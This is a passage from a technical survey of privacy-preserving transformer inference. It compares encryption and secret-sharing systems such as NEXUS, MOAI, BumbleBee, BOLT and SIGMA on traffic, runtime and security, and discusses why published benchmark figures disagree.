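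Themis also protects less than the other systems. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, and the client itself looks up its tokens in the embedding table, so it needs a copy of about 525 million of the model's weights. The encryption probably also falls short of the usual 128-bit security level. NEXUS and MOAI reach that level with moduli of 1,763 and 1,743 bits. Themis uses polynomials of the same length, but its stated primes multiply to a modulus of about 2,240 bits, and a longer modulus makes the encryption easier to break.

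Fan and colleagues list a faster result of 85 seconds for Llama 2 with seven billion weights, running on eight RTX 4090 graphics processors. The input had 4,096 tokens, but only the last 128 were encrypted.

### Generating text token by token

A non-interactive protocol gives one answer per request, so to generate text, the client has to decrypt each new token, add it to the prompt and send another request. Generating 100 tokens takes 100 rounds, which would take about ten hours if every pass took as long as Themis's pass over 128 tokens.

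Storing the keys and values of earlier tokens would avoid most of this work, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues knew of no encrypted version. In their test of Llama 3 8B, a one-token input took 26.9 seconds on average and an eight-token input took 224.5 seconds, so the time per token was almost the same. This does not show that generation is efficient, because the times are averages over a batch. If the batch fills every slot, as in the BERT test, it contains 32,768 separate one-token inputs and would take about ten days. The one-token test also has no earlier tokens for the new one to attend to, and its total time is a sum of separately measured steps.

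The server also has to choose the next token, because sending the client every token's score would reveal more about the model. NEXUS finds the highest score under encryption. It compares the vector of scores with a rotated copy of itself, keeps the larger number in each slot and repeats this with longer rotations. Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens takes about 17 comparisons, while an earlier method needs one for every token. This step took 110 seconds on 32 threads and 5.1 seconds on four A100s.

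### What the client gains and what it costs

The main advantage is that the client can go offline while the server works. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give the example of hospital diagnosis, where people can wait for an answer but may not want to keep a computer busy. Network delay hardly matters, and the server's graphics processors never wait for a message. However, the client first has to send the keys that the server needs for rotations and bootstrapping, and at these parameters each key is at least as large as a full ciphertext.

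Running the whole model under encryption requires much more computation on the server. Zhu and colleagues name computationally heavy key switches, long chains of multiplications and frequent bootstrapping as the main drawbacks of relying on encryption alone, and in EncFormer they return to secret shares for the non-linear functions.

Computing those functions under encryption also makes the result depend on assumptions about the data. A polynomial approximates GELU or an exponential well only within a chosen interval, and the error can become very large outside it. NEXUS assumes that inputs to GELU lie between −8 and 8, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues observed values from −20 to 10 in BERT-base. The server cannot detect when a value leaves the interval. A wider interval is safer but needs a higher-degree polynomial, which can use more levels and require more bootstrapping.

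With suitable intervals, the loss of accuracy can be small. MOAI scored 93.8 percent on the SST-2 film reviews with encrypted inputs and 93.9 percent without encryption. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on SST-2 and 2.0 points on RTE.

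## How the systems compare when measured together

Most of the papers covered so far either measured the product of a 128 × 768 input and a 768 × 768 weight matrix, or describe their protocol in enough detail for us to calculate the resources it would need for this product. The product is the output projection in BERT-base. It is a cleaner test than a whole model because it excludes softmax and GELU.

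### One product by every method

In the table, "m" marks a measured value and "c" a calculated one. Traffic is everything the parties send after the input arrives. A round is one message, or several sent at the same time. Calculated times include only transmission, at 1 gigabit per second. All entries exclude truncation and conversions between moduli.

| Method | Traffic (MB) | Time (s) | Rounds | Setup | Extra trust |
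|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer | 18,850 m | 160 m | 2 | short initial transfers | none |
| Coefficient packing, uncompressed | 30.2 m | 0.66 m | 2 | keys | none |
| Coefficient packing, packed entry by entry | 5.0 m | 7.07 m | 2 | keys | none |
| BumbleBee | 5.0 m | 0.51 m | 2 | keys | none |
| Rhombus | 2.7 m | 0.63 m | 2 | keys | none |
| BOLT | 4.5 m | 0.40 m | 2 | rotation keys | none |
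| FASTLMPI | 275 c | 2.2 c | 2 | keys | none |
| Nimbus | 3.1 m | not reported | 1 | 180 MB of encrypted weights, once | none |
| Masks prepared under encryption | 0.8 c | 0.006 c | 1 | one encrypted product per inference | none |
| VOLE, as in CipherGPT | 0.5 c | 0.004 c | 1 | about 1.85 GB per group of products | none |
| Beaver triples, as in CrypTen | 11.0 c | 0.04 c | 1 | 12.6 MB, or 0.8 MB with seeds | dealer |
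| Beaver triples, weights masked once | 1.6 c | 0.006 c | 1 | 0.8 MB with seeds | dealer |
| SIGMA | 1.2 c | 0.005 c | 1 | 9.8 MB | dealer |
| PUMA | 2.4 c | 0.006 c | 1 | seeds | no two of three servers collude |
| MOAI | 0 | 0.03 m | 0 | large evaluation keys | none |

Lu and colleagues measured the first four rows on the same two machines, with 64-bit shares, 25 threads and a 1-gigabit link, so those rows are comparable. The times in these rows exclude key generation. The times for Rhombus and BOLT were measured over 3-gigabit links, with four threads for Rhombus and 32 for BOLT. The BOLT time is one twelfth of its time for the whole model. The FASTLMPI figure assumes that the client can use the same ciphertexts for all 12 blocks of output columns.

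MOAI's times are averages over a batch of 256 inputs. Zhang and colleagues report 0.41 seconds per input on an H200 graphics processor for the output projections of all 12 layers, or 0.03 seconds per projection. On 56 processor cores, one projection takes 0.14 seconds per input. A client with only one input would wait as long as for a full batch, about 9 seconds per projection on the graphics processor and 36 on the cores.

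### Break-even bandwidths

Oblivious transfer (OT) sends 18.41 GB for this product, or 158 gigabits. Sending that much data in 0.51 seconds, the time BumbleBee needs for the whole product, would require a link of 158/0.51 ≈ 310 gigabits per second. Even that would leave no time for OT's computation, which took most of the 110 seconds in Hao and colleagues' test on a fast network. OT is therefore not a realistic choice for large products at this ring width.

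Beaver triples are faster than homomorphic encryption if the link is fast enough. With triples, each party sends 44 megabits and computes two matrix products on unencrypted integers, about 150 million multiplications in all. At a billion multiplications per second on each of 25 threads, this takes 0.006 seconds. BumbleBee, which uses homomorphic encryption, sends 42 megabits in total but spends about 0.47 seconds on work other than sending data. Triples are therefore faster above roughly 4 megabits per second if the link carries both directions at once, or above about 100 megabits per second if the two directions share its capacity.

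These figures assume the parties already hold the triple. If the dealer delivers all of it after the request arrives, each party must receive another 50 megabits. Triples are then faster above about 115 megabits per second, assuming the dealer has a separate link of that speed to each party. None of these estimates include network delay, which slightly favours triples because they take one round instead of two.

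With a dealer, secret sharing can also use less traffic than homomorphic encryption. If the parties mask the weights once and the dealer uses seeds, each product takes 1.6 MB online and 0.8 MB for delivery. The total of 2.4 MB is less than half of BumbleBee's 5 MB.

The online messages are the same no matter who prepares the randomness. If a dealer supplies it, sharing needs little traffic and little computation. Without a dealer, the traffic and computation needed to prepare it depend on the method the two parties choose. For this product, OT takes about 18 GB of traffic, while preparation under encryption takes about 5 MB with BumbleBee's method. It is therefore too simple to say that sharing saves computation and encryption saves traffic.

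### BERT-base from end to end

Lu and colleagues also compared whole systems on BERT-base with 128 tokens. They used a 1-gigabit network with a ping time of 0.5 milliseconds and a 400-megabit network with a ping time of 4 milliseconds.

| System | 1 Gbit/s (min) | 400 Mbit/s (min) | Traffic (GB) | Origin of the figures | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | about 34 | – | 76.50 | copied from its paper | no |
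| BOLT | 8.89 | 16.90 | 59.61 | code rerun | no |
| SIGMA | about 4 | about 12 | 34.37 | estimated from its paper | dealer |
| MPCFormer | 2.79 | 5.09 | 12.08 | code rerun | dealer |
| PUMA | 2.19 | 4.55 | 10.77 | code rerun | three servers |
| BumbleBee | 2.55 | 4.86 | 6.40 | measured | no |

The comparison between BumbleBee and BOLT is the most reliable, because Lu and colleagues ran both systems on their own machines and neither system uses a third party. BumbleBee was 3.5 times as fast as BOLT on both networks and sent about a ninth as much data.

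BumbleBee also nearly matched the systems with a third party. Lu and colleagues write that it is 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than MPCFormer and PUMA on the faster network. That range fits their BERT-large results, but on BERT-base BumbleBee was faster than MPCFormer and only 1.16 times slower than PUMA. They also suggest that BumbleBee can be faster than both on the slower network. There, GPT-2 with 64 tokens took 2.05 minutes with BumbleBee, 2.42 with PUMA and 2.85 with MPCFormer, but PUMA was still slightly faster for both BERT models.

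The MPCFormer row was probably measured without the simplified functions that gave MPCFormer its speed, because its 12.08 GB matches the traffic that Dong and colleagues measured for MPCFormer with the original softmax and GELU. The figure probably also excludes the dealer's deliveries, since Lu and colleagues count the messages sent by the two parties. For SIGMA, however, they added the keys for both parties and assumed that they all cross one link. With a separate link to each party, delivery would take half as long.

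### Where the time goes

Measurements of MPCFormer and BumbleBee suggest opposite priorities. In MPCFormer's run with 512 tokens, communication for the matrix products took 2.5 of 59.0 seconds, or 4 percent. The 2024 survey by Li and colleagues attributes 12.7 percent of runtime to matrix multiplication for BERT-base under secret sharing with a dealer. The same share of MPCFormer's run would be 7.5 seconds, which is plausible once local arithmetic is included. The survey concludes that matrix multiplication is no longer a significant bottleneck when there is a helper party.

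For BumbleBee, by contrast, Lu and colleagues put the share at 70 to 95 percent. Their GPT-2 run falls below that range, at 56 percent. In their LLaMA-7B run, it is 70 percent, or 87 percent excluding the time they do not assign to any operation.

The dealer accounts for part of the contrast, because without one BumbleBee's parties have to do the encrypted work themselves. BumbleBee's faster protocols for softmax and GELU also raise the products' share. The network can have as large an effect. In BOLT, the products' share fell from 71 percent on the fast network to 5 percent on the slow one.

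Even the choice of software library can change which part of the computation takes longest. Zhu and colleagues built one version of EncFormer with the encryption library Liberate.FHE and CrypTen's secret sharing. On BERT-base, the encrypted products took 172.6 of 179.7 seconds, or 96 percent. Their main version uses PhantomFHE, whose basic operations are about ten times as fast, and a sharing library based on OT. It took 2.1 minutes in total. If the products ran ten times as fast, they would take only about 17 of those 126 seconds. The rest would go mainly to the non-linear functions and conversions, which took about 7 seconds with CrypTen. Part of this difference again comes from who prepares the randomness, because CrypTen relies on a dealer.

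### Why published figures disagree

Five teams measured Iron's method on the 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product and reported between 15.45 MB (Hao and colleagues) and 47.65 MB (Pang and colleagues) of traffic. Four also reported times, from 0.58 to 1.71 seconds, and the version with the most traffic was the fastest. All five used the same packing, so the differences come from the encryption parameters, the width of the shares, the machines and the quality of the program.

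The table gives examples of what else varies between papers.

| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | BOLT took 185 seconds at 3 Gbit/s, 533 at 1 Gbit/s and 2,855 at 100 Mbit/s |
| Threads | Researchers timed encrypted products with 4, 25 or 32 threads |
| Processors | MOAI averaged 575 seconds per input on 56 cores and 141 on an H200 |
| Share width | BumbleBee uses 64 bits, SIGMA 50 and Rhombus 37 |
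| Length of the text | The 7-billion-weight model received 8 tokens in BumbleBee and 128 in SIGMA |
| Batch size | MOAI's times are averages over 256 inputs, while THOR ran one input |
| Excluded setup | SIGMA's online phase took 1.7 seconds, after 14.3 seconds to send the keys |
| Changed models | MPCFormer's simpler functions cut the time from 59.0 to about 11.2 seconds |
| Reimplemented baselines | Iron's traffic is 76.5 GB by its own paper's figures and 281 GB in a reimplementation |

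Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, compared every pair of 62 systems on eight points: what the system protects, whom it trusts, the type of model, how closely the protected model follows the original, which overheads the measurements include, batching, the network, and whether the paper reports enough detail. Of 1,891 pairs, 395 had compatible models and workloads. Only one pair passed on all eight points, and in that pair one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system.

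Differences in trust ruled out the most pairs (1,422), followed by differences in how closely the protected model follows the original (999). As a pair, BOLT and BumbleBee passed six of the eight tests. The other two were undecided because BOLT does not state whether its costs are averaged over several inputs, and BumbleBee reports rounds only for individual components.

The audit applies to figures taken from separate papers, so it does not invalidate a comparison like Lu and colleagues' rerun of BOLT, in which one team ran both systems on the same machines. The audit is also too lenient in some ways. None of its eight tests concerns the processor, so a pair could pass even if only one system ran on a graphics processor. It also groups MPCFormer and SHAFT, which need a dealer, with BOLT and BumbleBee as relatively comparable systems.

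Das and colleagues also looked for the cause of each reported improvement. Better cryptographic protocols contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but something else also changed in each of these, such as the model, the hardware or how resource use was counted. Their classification involves judgement. A language model's independent extraction of the same facts matched theirs on 70 percent of the fields, although they corrected only 4 percent after checking the disagreements.

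### Rankings from 2025 and 2026

Among two-party systems that combine encryption with sharing, Zhu and colleagues rank EncFormer first, followed by BLB, BumbleBee and BOLT. EncFormer and BLB use graphics processors. The results for the other systems are supposed to come from their own papers, but the BumbleBee figures are much higher than those Lu and colleagues published for nearly identical networks. The times below are in minutes.

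| System and source | GPT-2, 64 tokens, 1 Gbit/s | GPT-2, 400 Mbit/s | BERT-base, 128 tokens, 1 Gbit/s | BERT-base, 400 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT, rerun by Lu and colleagues | – | – | 8.89 | 16.90 |
| BOLT, given by Zhu and colleagues | 7.6 | 12.4 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| BumbleBee, measured by Lu and colleagues | 1.48 | 2.05 | 2.55 | 4.86 |
| BumbleBee, given by Zhu and colleagues | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
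| BLB, given by Zhu and colleagues | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| EncFormer | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

At 1 gigabit per second, using Lu and colleagues' own measurements of BumbleBee reduces EncFormer's lead on BERT-base from a factor of 2.0 to 1.2. On GPT-2, BumbleBee is then slightly faster, even though it ran on ordinary processors. The higher BumbleBee times in Zhu and colleagues' table may come from a later rerun on other machines. BOLT is slowest with either set of times, but the order of the other three systems is less certain than it appears in that table. EncFormer has a clearer advantage on slower networks because it sends less data.

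When Cheng and colleagues reran the systems on BERT-base at 1 gigabit per second, BumbleBee took 3.1 minutes. SHAFT's online phase took only 7 percent less time than that, and SHAFT was slower than BumbleBee once its offline phase was included. Kei and Chow's revised paper, however, reports that SHAFT is 2.6 to 3.7 times as fast as BumbleBee on a local network. SHAFT sends more data online, so its advantage depends on a fast link.

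Zhu and colleagues also compared EncFormer with systems that encrypt the whole model, running them all on the same encryption library. On BERT-base, THOR took 623 seconds and Powerformer, which replaces softmax and layer normalisation with simpler functions, took 344 seconds. The version of EncFormer built on that library took 180 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and 218 seconds at 100 megabits per second with high latency. Returning to shares was faster even on a poor network, mainly because EncFormer avoids bootstrapping, which took 338 seconds in THOR and 104 seconds in Powerformer.

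MOAI narrows this gap for large batches. When Zhang and colleagues used Powerformer's simpler functions in MOAI, it averaged 152 seconds per input on an A100.

GPUs have sped up encrypted inference, but the software matters at least as much. MOAI ran 4.1 times as fast on an H200 as on 56 CPU cores. Zhu and colleagues found that a rotation on an A100 took 2.3 milliseconds with PhantomFHE and 32.7 with Liberate.FHE, about 14 times as long. PhantomFHE had no bootstrapping in those tests, so Zhu and colleagues could not use it to compare EncFormer with the fully encrypted systems.

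### Three approaches on the same hardware

Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, tested an optimised version of CrypTen, SIGMA and NEXUS on the same type of machine, with an A6000 graphics processor for each party. They measured computation time and calculated network time from the number of rounds and message sizes. The table gives the time in seconds for one BERT-base input of 128 tokens. One gigabyte per second is eight times the speed of Lu and colleagues' faster network.

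| Bandwidth and round-trip delay | CrypTen, online | CrypTen, with offline | SIGMA, online | SIGMA, with offline | NEXUS (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 5.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 149 |
| 1 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 8.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 |
| 50 GB/s, 70 ms | 182 | 183 | 33 | 38 | 149 |
| 1 GB/s, 70 ms | 186 | 187 | 34 | 55 | 149 |
| 70 MB/s, 70 ms | 232 | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 |

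Excluding the offline phase, SIGMA is the fastest on every network. Including it, CrypTen is faster than SIGMA on the two networks with a short delay, and SIGMA is faster than CrypTen on two of the three networks with a long delay. On the slowest network, sending SIGMA's keys takes so long that NEXUS is the fastest. Huang and colleagues consider the long delays more realistic because two servers in the same building may not be independent.

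The NEXUS column is probably too favourable. The model did not fit in the memory of one graphics processor, so Huang and colleagues estimated the largest product from a smaller one. The NEXUS program also lacks the conversions between packings discussed earlier. The 149 seconds is four times the batch average of 37.3 seconds that the NEXUS paper reports for four graphics processors. This may be a coincidence, but if it is not, a single input would take far longer than 149 seconds.

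The order changes again with batches of 128 inputs and the offline phase included, with CrypTen processing the most inputs per second on all five networks. On the slowest network, it processed 0.017 inputs per second, compared with 0.007 for NEXUS and 0.003 for SIGMA. Batching spreads the network delay over many inputs, which helps CrypTen most because it needs the most rounds. SIGMA gains less because every input needs its own keys. Huang and colleagues ran NEXUS with one input at a time because of its memory use. They estimated that its largest BERT-base layer would need 112 GB of memory on the graphics processor, while CrypTen used 4 GB and SIGMA used 1.8 GB.
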